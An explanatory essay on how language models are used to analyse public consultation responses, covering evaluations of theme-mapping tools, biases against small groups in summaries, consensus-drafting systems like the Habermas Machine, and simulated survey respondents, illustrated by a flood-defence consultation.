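In the water review, Consult matched at least one of the two expert groups on 83% of responses, while the groups matched each other on 55%. This comparison also needs care, because Consult had two chances to match and each group had only one. Reviewers in a single group left Consult's labels unchanged on 64% to 69% of responses, which is still higher than 55%, but by a much smaller margin.

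If 64% and 69% are the figures for the two groups, both groups accepted Consult's labels on about 50% of responses (64 + 69 − 83). They agreed with each other but not with Consult on only about 5%. This could mean either that Consult is nearly always right when experts agree, or that experts tend to leave a label unchanged when it looks good enough.

In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague chose the themes he or she thought were right. DSIT reported that Consult matched the senior colleague's themes 62% of the time, while the advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. This result is less favourable to Consult than later ones, though the test was small and gave no credit for partial matches. It also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

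The Department for Transport ran both kinds of test on the CAT and published them side by side.

| | Blind test | Live use, reviewers saw the tool's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human themes that the tool found | 75% (165 themes, 11 questions) | 90% (480 themes, 32 questions) |
| Mean F1 for theme mapping | 0.75 (about 9,100 answers) | 0.93 (720 answers, 7 questions) |

The gap could exist because the tool's answer influenced people in the live tests, a risk the department acknowledged. But the live tests also used different questions, and some used newer models. In the blind test, another language model judged whether two themes had the same meaning, and it made some mistakes. The gap is smaller when the questions come from the same exercise. On three questions from a call for ideas about transport strategy, the CAT found 64%, 78% and 82% of the human themes in the blind test, compared with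 84% across all 19 questions from that exercise in live use. A blind test on the live questions would show how much of the gap remains when the questions are the same.

The department also wrote that human review brings the chance of finding every main theme close to 100%. The live test couldn't establish that, because it used the reviewers' final list as the correct answer. If both the tool and the reviewers overlooked the tenants' road, the test would not record it as missing.

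Blind comparisons with other people's labels mostly favour the CAT, but by narrow margins. On all eight questions labelled by paid online workers, the tool agreed with human labellers more than they agreed with each other, on a measure that corrects for chance agreement (Cohen's kappa or a close relative). On the one blind question where the department's own researchers had both labelled a sample, they scored 0.77 with each other and the CAT scored 0.60 with them. That sample had only 50 comments, but it is the evaluation's closest comparison between the tool and trained staff.

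### A jump from 0.4 to 0.86

Consult did much worse at first on responses from a website campaign about losing Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. In the double review phase, with 1,000 answers to each of three questions, its F1 scores against the two sets of reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, while the two sets scored about 0.48 against each other. In the single review phase, with 500 answers per question, Consult scored about 0.86.

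The most favourable explanation is that a better list of themes removed the confusion. The campaign study had the same structure as the main one, in which experts gave feedback on the themes between phases. Low agreement between the reviewers suggests that the themes were hard to apply. But the second batch of answers may have been easier, the reviewers may have had more practice, or the second group may have accepted more of what the tool had ticked.

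Incubator for AI called the results encouraging and suggested that Consult might surpass the usual agreement between people. The second phase can't support that suggestion because it didn't compare two people's labels. Two reviewers could have relabelled some of the original answers using the final list, without seeing Consult's ticks. If their scores had also risen to around 0.86, the list would probably explain the increase.

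### Themes that few people mention

The Incubator tested whether errors in mapping would change a consultation's findings. It ranked the themes for each question by how often they came up, once using Consult's labels and once using the reviewers'. Themes moved by half a place on average between the two rankings, and only 4 out of 140 moved more than two places.

This test left out every theme with fewer than 5% of the responses to its question. That makes statistical sense, because a rare theme can jump several places when two or three labels change. The Incubator also argued that rare themes matter less to the overall interpretation. That is wrong in the valley, where the ten comments about the road make up only 2% of the total but describe how people could die.

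Published summaries can have a stricter cut-off. When the Independent Water Commission reported what people meant by "other" priorities for the water system, it listed the top five themes from 361 answers. The fifth theme appeared in 9% of the answers, so a concern that 25 people raised would not have made the list.

The CAT searches for rare themes to try to deal with this. The department calls them "golden insights", meaning points that only a few people make but that matter for policy. In live use, the tool found 90% of the 749 rare themes on the reviewers' final lists. For a consultation on driving test bookings, it found all of them, meaning the reviewers added none.

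But that consultation drew an average of 25,600 answers per question. If a reviewer reads 120 of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one comment from a group of ten people is under 5%. Reviewers can confirm that a golden insight is real and useful, but at this scale they can rarely discover that one is missing. The blind datasets combined rare and main themes, so they don't provide a separate score for finding rare ones either.

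Traditional analysis has the same weakness. Under the Department for Transport's guidance, researchers build their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses, so they would nearly always miss a point made by ten people out of 25,600. A model that processes every comment might find it. This is probably the best argument for using a model on behalf of small groups, but nobody has tested it properly. An evaluator could plant ten realistic comments about an unusual danger among thousands of others and measure how often the danger appears in the final list of themes.

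### Whether errors fall on particular people

A subgroup gap is a difference in a model's performance between groups of people. The Incubator looked for a gap between people who reported a health condition or disability and those who did not.

| Reported a health condition or disability | Mean F1 | Answers that reviewers changed | "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.819 | 27.0% | 4.41% |
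| No | 0.815 | 27.6% | 4.39% |
| Preferred not to say | 0.808 | 25.8% | 5.80% |

The first two rows are almost the same, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the study's margins of error imply roughly five answers from disabled people for every one from a non-disabled person, so the model had plenty of disabled people's comments from which to build its themes. In the valley, by contrast, the people at risk wrote 6% of the comments. The category "disabled" is also very broad, and groups people with mild asthma with people who have severe learning disabilities.

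People who preferred not to say were about a third more likely to make a point that was not on the list. The Incubator judged the difference too small to matter because Cramér's V, a measure of association, was 0.02, and by convention even a "small" effect starts at 0.1. But V stays low when an event is rare. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it would have been only about 0.05 even if this group's rate had been double the others'. The gap is modest, but the ratio of the rates is a better guide to it than V.

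The Incubator tested only this one personal characteristic, while the Department for Transport tested six: age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language. It compared the CAT's labels with blind human labels on 3,612 answers from about 1,200 people, and these characteristics explained almost none of the variation in F1. People whose main language was not English scored 0.01 lower, well within the margin of error. Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents scored 0.03 higher than white ones.

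These people came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so they were comfortable writing online. Only 11 were aged 70 or over and 7 had no formal qualifications, too few to analyse. The CAT also worked from a list of themes that people had written, so the test couldn't show whether the tool overlooks some groups when it writes the list itself. The department cited research by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao in which models' labelling errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed, though not in a consistent direction.

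An overall average would not reveal a gap for a group as small as the ten tenants. Suppose the tool scores 0.40 on each of their comments, as it did on the one about the wheelchair, and 0.82 on the other 490:

(490 × 0.82 + 10 × 0.40) / 500 = 0.81

The average barely changes, although the gap is 0.42. Even if the tool scored zero on all ten, the average would still be 0.80. The authority should therefore score the park's comments separately, using labels from someone who has not seen the tool's labels. With only 30 comments the score will be rough, so the official should also look at which themes the tool missed.

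### What the public wants people to check

*How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports on 18 discussion sessions that the innovation charity Nesta held with a total of 144 people in May and June 2025. After hearing how the AI tool Consult works, 60% felt positive about its use and 18% felt negative. Fewer people, 42%, were comfortable with the level of risk, and 34% were not. When asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85% chose human oversight.

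Many doubted that the tool could handle regional slang, sarcasm or emotional language. They also wanted more human checking when an issue was sensitive or local. More than three quarters still worried that someone might manipulate the system by feeding it misleading material, even after hearing how the developers planned to address this. The Incubator replied that it was testing Consult on dialects, slang and sarcasm, and working with academics on manipulation.

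These people had spent three and a half hours learning about one tool, so their views are better informed than those in a typical poll but may not match those of the wider public. Nesta later said that 40% of the UK public trust the public sector to use AI responsibly.

### How many comments to read

Suppose a share *p* of the comments mention a theme, and an official reads *n* of them at random. The chance that any one comment lacks the theme is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* lack it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of seeing the theme at least once, the official needs to bring that down to 0.05:

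n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and the answer rounds up to the next whole comment.

| Share of comments with the theme | Comments to read |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The required sample size depends on how rare the theme is, and barely on the total number of comments unless the sample is a large share of them. If exactly 10 of 500 comments are relevant, a sample of about 129 is enough, rather than 149.

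Annex 3 of the Department for Transport's evaluation sets out a method for estimating how many comments someone must read to see every main theme. The department simulated 200,000 consultations, recorded how often a random sample included all the themes, and fitted a statistical model to the results. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each with a share of at least 5%, the department's calculator gives a recommended sample of 120.

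The simple formula gives 59 comments for one such theme, and the department's figure of 120 is higher mostly because there are fourteen other themes to find. If all 15 themes were at 5% and occurred independently, a reader of 59 comments would have only a 47% chance of seeing them all. Raising that chance to 95% would take 111 comments, which is close to 120. The department's simulation counted a reader as successful after finding at least 95% of the themes, which means all of them when there are 15, but lets the reader miss one when there are 20.

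The 5% minimum matters more than the choice of method. It comes from a research company's suggestion about what should count as a main theme, and the department warned that the results are sensitive to it. If each of the 15 themes appeared in only 1% of comments, the same calculation would require 566 comments instead of 111. The department told reviewers to treat the calculator's number as a starting point and to continue if they were still finding new themes. That helps, but a reviewer who has seen nothing about the road has no particular reason to continue.

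All of these numbers are correct only if the reader recognises the theme when it appears, and a single sentence about a flooded road might look like a minor detail. Reading every comment from people whom officials have already identified as exposed is more reliable than enlarging the random sample, but the comment form has to ask for an address. The authority could read all 30 comments from the park and a random 149 from the town, where others may be at risk, such as the man in the basement flat.

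In the valley, officials should go further and read all 500 comments. Reviewers of the CAT's themes took one to five hours per 100 responses, so this would take 5 to 25 hours, which is little time for a decision that could flood sixty homes. An authority with 50,000 comments would have to read a sample. In both cases, officials should write down the themes they find before they open the tool's list.

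## Writing summaries that represent minorities

The river authority's board is unlikely to read all 500 comments, even if theme mapping labels every comment about the flooded road correctly. It will read a summary, perhaps a page long, which officials may ask a language model to write. A summary that short has to leave out most of what people said, and a point that few people made is the easiest to drop.

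### How accurate sentences can leave people out

Suppose the model writes this for the board:

"Most residents want protection from the river as soon as possible, and many favour the high wall. Residents also raised concerns about construction traffic, the look of the wall and road access. Some asked how the authority will pay for the work."

Every sentence in the summary is true and well supported by the comments. But the board could not learn from it that sixty households may be unable to get out, because it reduces the tenants' warning to "access by road" and lists this alongside the look of the wall.

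Checking a summary sentence by sentence tests its precision, which is perfect here, but not its recall, because an omitted point leaves no sentence to check. A claim about "most" residents can also obscure the park tenants' views. Since 470 of the 500 comments came from the town, the claim can be true even if every tenant disagrees with it.

A length limit makes the problem worse. If the model gives each point space in proportion to the number of people who made it, a point made in ten of 500 comments gets 2% of the text, or five words of a 250-word page. That is enough to write "The park's road floods first", but not to add that there is no other road.

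### The size of the minority gap

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, measured how well models' summaries represent individual people. They collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tariffs, tipping and vaccination. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, first wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers call the full dataset DeliberationBank.

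Collecting ratings for every new summary would be expensive, so the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. On ratings held back from training, its predictions correlated at about 0.48 with people's actual ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best general-purpose model averaged about 0.20, and none exceeded 0.4 on any single measure. An authority that asks a general-purpose model to check whether another model's summary is fair to residents would therefore learn little about what residents think of it.

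The researchers next had 18 models summarise the opinions and scored the summaries with DeliberationJudge. To study minorities, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented people who said yes less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI had changed people's lives. When the researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions on all ten questions, the gap averaged 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups.

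These gaps are larger than they look, because the researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which one point of the original five-point scale equals only 0.125. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about two-thirds of an original point, and 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall score.

Still, the gaps are DeliberationJudge's estimates, not people's own ratings, and the tool was least reliable at ranking models on representativeness. Unusual opinions are also hard to cover in any short text, and the study did not include human-written summaries for comparison. A "minority" in DeliberationBank is someone with an uncommon opinion, who may not be in any danger.

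Choosing a more capable model does not seem to be enough. Each model's average gap across the ten questions was between 0.031 and 0.040, even though the models ranged from very small ones to some of the strongest of the time. They date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Supplying more comments didn't help much either, since overall scores rose until a model had about 100 opinions to summarise and then levelled off.

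The paper's abstract also warns that the order of the comments can bias a summary, but the researchers' test does not support this. They gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent difference in how the summaries treated opinions near the start of the list and opinions near the end. Shuffling the comments is easy and harmless, but it probably won't get the tenants' road into the summary.

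### The Habermas Machine

Another approach is to draft a text for a group and let its members vote on it and criticise it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system that does this, which they built at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion. Some of the team had published a simpler forerunner in 2022, but the Habermas Machine is the starting point for much of the later debate about group statements written by models. It works as follows:

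1. Each member of a small group, usually of five people, privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
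5. Members rank the best drafts themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system drafts new statements that take account of the critiques, and the members rank those.

In the researchers' experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result is weak evidence about how the system compares with professionals. Participants also preferred the revised statement to the first in about two-thirds of cases.

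The researchers checked whether the statements favoured the majority. They used software to place each opinion and each group statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", then calculated how much weight each statement gave to each side. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements gave them a matching weight of 0.29, and the revised statements gave them 0.36. This is probably because the first draft appealed to the majority, people in the minority objected, and the system used their objections to revise the statement.

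This is encouraging evidence that a chance to object helps a minority. But the measure only records which side a statement leans towards, so a statement could move a long way towards Plan B without mentioning the road. The minorities were also much larger than the park's 6%. If the river authority formed groups of five households at random, about 73% of the groups would have nobody from the park to object.

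People's opinions also changed during the process, more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused this, and it is normal for people to change their minds after hearing others' reasons. However, a tenant in the valley who comes to agree with the town's view will still have their home flooded.

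### Objections to aiming for agreement

Several critics object to the goal of the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its design overemphasises agreement and reduces people's role to producing and rating opinions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement it produces and whom it includes. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe points out that Habermas himself did not want discussion to be organised around reaching consensus. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers built a system to bring people together and then, in their experiments, counted people's coming together as success.

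Oleart and Palomo Hernández, in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object more broadly to treating democratic problems as technical ones. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, the political theorists Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding the design choices behind it.

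Tessler and his colleagues partly anticipated the complaint about consensus. They wrote that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that developers could also prompt the system to highlight areas of disagreement.

The river authority should still take the complaint seriously. Everybody in the valley could endorse "The authority should protect all residents from flooding", but that would not help the board choose between the plans. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that seeking endorsement from very large groups might lead to short, bland statements. They also warn that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for people who are from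 under-represented groups or who write in non-standard English. This is serious because the system would then cast the wrong vote on a tenant's behalf. The paper suggests letting people see and correct the predictions.

One proposal would divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to trace, but the idea still needs testing.

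The seating plan would matter a great deal to the park households. With random seating, about 54 of the 100 tables would have no park household, and most of the others would have only one or two. If the park households sat together, they would fill six tables. If all six were in one cluster, they would form a majority there, and the households' view could reach the final round as one of ten statements. If the organisers put each table in a different cluster, each would face nine town tables.

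Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, try to help the person whom a statement suits least. They represent each person with a language model prompted with that person's opinion. A person's score for a text is the sum of the log probabilities that their model assigns to its tokens. A search then applies the maximin rule, building the text token by token and looking for the one whose lowest score from any person is as high as possible.

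The method gave the least satisfied person a better score than the Habermas Machine did. But the scores came from language models, so they don't show that real people would feel better represented. Also, the least satisfied person may not be the one in most danger. A town resident who opposes all public spending might dislike every draft more than the tenants do, and the search would then adjust the text to suit him.

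### Several statements instead of one

A single statement forces a compromise between people who may want opposite things. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead produces a short list of statements, each expressing a whole viewpoint. It builds on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, by using a language model to write new options and predict how people would rate them.

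The list of statements should meet a standard called justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people should have a statement that represents it. If the list has five statements for 100 people, any 20 who agree with each other should have one that represents them.

Fish and colleagues use a stricter version, balanced justified representation, which assigns each person to one statement and divides people as equally as possible among the statements. A list fails if a group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some other statement at a certain level or higher, but all rate their assigned statements below that level. This still doesn't guarantee every member of the group a statement they rate that highly, because the list passes if just one of them has one.

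Their algorithm builds the list one statement at a time:

1. Consider every possible statement and the *n*/*k* remaining people who would rate it highest. Choose the statement for which the lowest rating among those people is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the list, assign those people to it and remove them.
3. Repeat with the people who remain until the list has *k* statements.

Suppose a group needs 200 people, and 200 like-minded people would all rate some statement at 5 or higher. The algorithm will then assign at least one of them to a statement they rate at 5 or higher. Consider the round in which it removes the first of them. All 200 were available at the start of that round, so the algorithm could have picked their statement, with a lowest rating of at least 5. Whatever it picked must have had a lowest rating at least as high, so the person it removed must have rated the chosen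 statement at 5 or higher.

The guarantee requires a model that always writes the best possible statement and predicts people's ratings correctly. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, which mispredicted ratings by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6 and ordered 87% of pairs of ratings correctly.

In a pilot, 100 US residents wrote about abortion policy, and the algorithm turned their answers into five statements. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of these people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The algorithm did only modestly better than a plain request to GPT-4o for five representative statements, which 78 people rated "excellently" or "exceptionally" and which left three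 feeling less than "well" represented.

The plain request even served one small group better than the algorithm did. It produced a statement in favour of criminalising abortion in all cases, which five people rated "exceptionally". All five gave a lower rating to the statement they received from the algorithm's list. This did not break the algorithm's guarantee, which, with 100 people and five statements, covered only groups of at least 20.

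### Why the park is owed no statement

The tenants are in a similar position. If the authority wants five statements from the valley's 1,000 households, a group needs 1,000 / 5 = 200 households to be entitled to one. The park has only 60. It would qualify only if the list had at least 17 statements, since 1,000 / 17 is about 59.

Even a list of 17 would be enough only if all 60 households agreed. If 45 wanted the second road and 15 wanted help to move away, representing the larger group would take a list of 23. If the authority counted comments instead of households, representing the ten comments about the road would take a list of 50, which is too long for a summary.

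The algorithm could still produce a statement that mentions the park. But with five statements, it would put the park households in batches of 200, each with at least 140 town households. A statement that has to satisfy everyone in such a batch will probably be vague about who should give up what.

Justified representation reflects how many people hold each view, as its designers intended. This describes public opinion well, but the board also needs to know who could get hurt, and a group's size does not show that. Proportional representation therefore does not protect a small group that bears most of the risk.

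The authority could weight households by what they have at stake in the choice of plan (1,700 a year in the park, 120 in the town). The park's 60 households would then have 60 × 1,700 = 102,000 of a total weight of 214,800, or 47%, which would entitle them to a statement even on a list of three. Fish and colleagues count everybody equally, so somebody would have to test this variant, and town residents would certainly dispute the weights. It is simpler to give the park and the town separate space.

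### Four ways to keep a small group in the summary

The authority could have the model summarise each exposed group's comments separately. The ten comments about the road would then be a third of the park's 30 comments, instead of 2% of all comments. If the model wrote five statements for the park alone, a like-minded group would need only six comments to have a claim to one, so the ten about the road would easily qualify. Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements, is a partial precedent. It groups people who vote alike and displays the views that each group shares (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues, 2024, *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*).

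Polis groups people by their votes, but the authority would have to group them by their exposure to flooding, using its flood map and visits. The park's summary would leave out the man in the basement flat in town, so another summary would need to include him. Very small groups also create a privacy problem. If only one tenant uses a wheelchair, and a comment mentions the wheelchair and complains about the rent, the park's owner will know who wrote it.

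Reserving space is less work. The authority could keep one of the board's five statements for the park, however many comments there are. The other 940 households would then share four statements, so a group among them would need 235 households to claim one, instead of 200. But reserving space guarantees only that there will be some text about the park. A model could satisfy the rule with a statement as vague as "Park residents have specific concerns about safety".

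In a minority report, the people who disagree write their own account, and the authority attaches it unedited to the main summary, much as a court publishes a dissenting judge's opinion. This is the best protection against a model that has softened or misunderstood a complaint, because the board also receives an account the model didn't write. It also demands the most from the tenants, who need time, confidence and someone willing to organise them. The night worker may have none of these, while a few retired engineers in the town could produce a polished report about the view from the riverside path. An authority that offers this option should provide someone to help the park's tenants write their report, and set a length limit for everyone.

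Finally, the group could approve the wording of any text that describes its views. Officials would send the draft to all 60 park households, collect corrections and revise it before the board sees it. The Habermas Machine experiments give this remedy some support, because critiques gave minorities more weight and most participants preferred the revised text.

The authority must count the park's approval separately. If 95% of town households approved a summary and every park household rejected it, overall approval would still be 89%. Fish and colleagues recommend a different check for important decisions, which they call "trust, but verify". Participants vote on the model's statements alongside statements that other participants wrote, and the organisers adopt the model's list only if the votes show no breach of justified representation. This check would catch many of the model's errors, but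 with five statements, at least 200 households would have to be dissatisfied for it to show a breach.

Some tenants won't reply when asked to approve the text, and their silence shouldn't be counted as consent. Others may be afraid to criticise the owner of the land under their homes, so replies should be confidential. If the tenants disagree among themselves, the text should describe the disagreement instead of merging their views into one.

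The best choice for the river authority is to summarize the park's comments separately, have the park's households approve that summary, and place it before the general one, with a minority report for any tenants who still object. With 30 comments and 60 addresses, this would take a few days at most. A model's first draft might say, "Some tenants are concerned about evacuation." Before it reached the board, the tenants might correct it to, "The only road out of the park floods before the homes do, so anyone who waits until water reaches the door can't drive out."

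## Using models to stand in for absent people

Theme mapping and summaries work only on what people have written. The park's 30 comments came from at most 30 of its 60 households, and the night worker may well live in one that sent nothing. An official could knock on those households' doors, but it would be quicker to tell a language model to answer as a park tenant and then ask this simulated stakeholder about Plan A.

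Speed is one attraction of simulated respondents, and cost is another. *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (University of Michigan Alumni Association, 2026) points out that polling has become far more expensive because fewer people respond to surveys. Typical uses of simulated respondents include estimating how opinions are distributed, probing the reactions of groups that are hard to recruit, and piloting surveys, according to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026). Simulated respondents are already on sale, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that Esomar, a market research association, has issued guidance for buyers.

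### How to make a simulated stakeholder

The simplest method is a persona prompt, such as "Speak from the perspective of a woman living in America." The model fills in everything else about her from patterns in its training text. For a tenant in a mobile home park, it would rely on whatever has been written about mobile homes, including by people who have never lived in one.

A richer method starts from survey data. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) describes how, in 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built "digital twins" of the people on its survey panel. Pew gave a model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers, then had it complete new questionnaires as that person. Pew's head of methods nevertheless says the organisation does not use AI to simulate public opinion (*Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten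 survey accuracy*, 2026).

Researchers can also let many agents react to one another. In *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026) created agents from 514 German survey respondents, each with 57 attributes, including age, income and driving habits. The agents rated their willingness to vote for a party that wanted to end sales of new combustion-engine cars on a scale from 1 to 6. In each of 16 simulated quarters, starting with the first quarter of 2025, every agent received the latest results for its state and the country and answered again.

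In the basic version, the agents received no news except each other's results, yet support rose, and many agents that started in the middle of the scale finished at 6. The wording of the prompts also affected the answers. One agent stayed at 6 throughout when the prompts had an environmental slant, but dropped to 4 in the third round when they were neutral. The simulated rounds run to the end of 2028, so nobody can yet check most of them against real opinion. An official who ran the same exercise on Plan A might mistake this kind of drift in the agents' answers for a growing consensus.

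### Misportrayal and flattening

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests whether persona prompts make models answer as real members of a group do. The study covered 16 American identities and 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to, for example a sighted person answering as someone with impaired vision. Four models from 2023 gave 100 answers per group to each question. The researchers used six measures to see whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

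The researchers used six measures to compare answers from four models with those of group members and outsiders, making 24 comparisons per group for each question. When asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' than to the members' in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. On two political questions combined, the counts were 27, 32 and 15 out of 48, in the same order. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one answer focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border. The researchers call this resemblance to outsiders' answers misportrayal. They did not find it in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message is offensive.

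This probably happens because people rarely state their disability or gender when they write online. When a text does mention a group, its author may well be an outsider. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to what Black participants wrote, though not all the way. Using names won't help the park, because nobody can tell from a name that someone rents a pitch there.

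The models also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than real members did. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of them in 100 attempts. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, did not solve the problem. At the highest setting, GPT-4 produced nonsense, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

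The researchers blame flattening on training that rewards the likeliest text, and they doubt that newer models will easily escape it. This explanation seems incomplete. Suppose 75% of tenants want the second road and 25% want help to move away. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what people actually wrote. If the model gives "road" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is:

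−0.75 ln(q) − 0.25 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when *q* is 0.75, so training of this kind favours the true split over a unanimous answer. Developers' later tuning is a more likely cause. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, compared matched models before and after tuning and found that tuning cut the variance of the models' estimates by a factor of about ten. If tuning is the cause, developers could change it.

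Newer models still have the problem. Wang, Shan and Ku tested 14 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Terra, on American surveys. They gave each model a real person's answers to eight questions, with or without that person's demographic record, and asked it to predict their other answers. The models made groups look more alike than they are. They preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality, most sharply for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

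The researchers also swapped the demographic records between people at random. Differences between groups then depended more on the label in the prompt than on the person whose answers came with it. A simulated survey can therefore show the expected gap between renters and owners merely because the prompts contain the word "renter".

More detailed profiles also reduce people's privacy. In the Pew sample, four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of people and eight earlier answers singled out 18%, but the two together singled out 90%. In a park of 60 households, much less information would be enough to single someone out.

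### Right totals, wrong people

A simulated population can match the real percentages on every question and still contain nobody who resembles a particular real person. Suppose 12 of 60 tenants have no car, 12 work at night, and 8 are in both groups. A simulation that gets both totals right but combines the answers at random will contain about 2.4 people in both groups (12 × 12 / 60). The board would badly underestimate how many tenants could miss a warning and have no way to leave.

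Kumagae and Kaneko measured this kind of failure. Across 100 survey questions, they calculated how far each real respondent was from the most similar simulated one. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people the simulation covers worst, and divided it by the same percentile for distances between real respondents. A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers people about as well as a second human sample would.

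Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one American survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on another, where lower scores are better. A crude method that drew each answer independently from the real percentages did better, at 1.16 and 1.25. Some models came close to the crude method or beat it when they were larger, reasoned more or had a fuller history of answers. None beat a statistical model that also used the correlations between pairs of answers, which scored 1.04 and 1.09. The comparison favours the statistical methods because they used the real answers. But an authority without real answers could not tell how inaccurate its simulated tenants were.

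### When a model's estimate beats a person's

Amin and colleagues make the best case for simulation. They point out that people who guess a group's average judgment are estimating a quantity that nobody observes directly. A model's guess estimates the same quantity, so the fair way to compare the two guesses is by their accuracy.

The main test used 120 online comments. For each comment, at least 50 members of a given group had said whether they personally found it toxic. Other people and several models then estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find it toxic. A single estimate from a model was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even if that person belonged to the group. For women, the model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

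An estimate that is only as accurate as four people's answers is a poor guide to a group's average. If a share *p* of the group would say yes, the typical error from asking *n* of them at random is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 4, this error is 24 percentage points. Asking 30 people would reduce it to 9 points, or less in a park with only 60 households.

Amin and colleagues expect models to do best when the group is broad, the budget is small, or the only people available to guess are outsiders. In their tests, the models' errors grew as groups became more specific, and generally as they became rarer. People were better than most models at judging how non-binary people's reactions to a comment differed from men's. Allowing models to reason at length often made their estimates worse, because they began to assess whether a comment met a definition of toxicity instead of estimating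 how many people would object to it.

These findings are compatible with the evidence on flattening, since a model can estimate a group's average well and still miss how much its members disagree. But they give the river authority little reason to simulate the park's tenants. The tenants are a small and specific group, the authority's officials know where they live, and the researchers warn against extending their results to policy questions without new tests.

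### A simulated public meeting

People who attend public meetings about transport tend to be older and richer than other residents, and more of them own cars. Nobody can rerun a real meeting with a different audience, so *AGORA* (Cho and Wu, 2026) simulated meetings. It drew groups of eight from a pool of 64 personas, using eight patterns of attendance, including one that favoured affluent older residents and another that favoured people who depend on public transport. An agent proposed a set of routes, the personas criticised it and voted, and the agent revised it, for up to eight rounds. In some runs, a plan also had to pass "gates", which required enough support, few unserved trips and limited differences in service between groups.

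Changing who attended made no statistically significant difference to the plans, but holding the discussion did. Although the process looked participatory, on the smaller of two test networks it more than halved the operator's costs compared with the starting plan and gave passengers a worse service. The share of trips that passengers could make without changing fell from 99% to about 79%, and the average cost to passengers rose by about 12%.

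The gates made the results more similar across audiences on the small network. On the larger one, they rejected at least half the plans for every audience, which suggests that an authority can't copy thresholds from one place to another.

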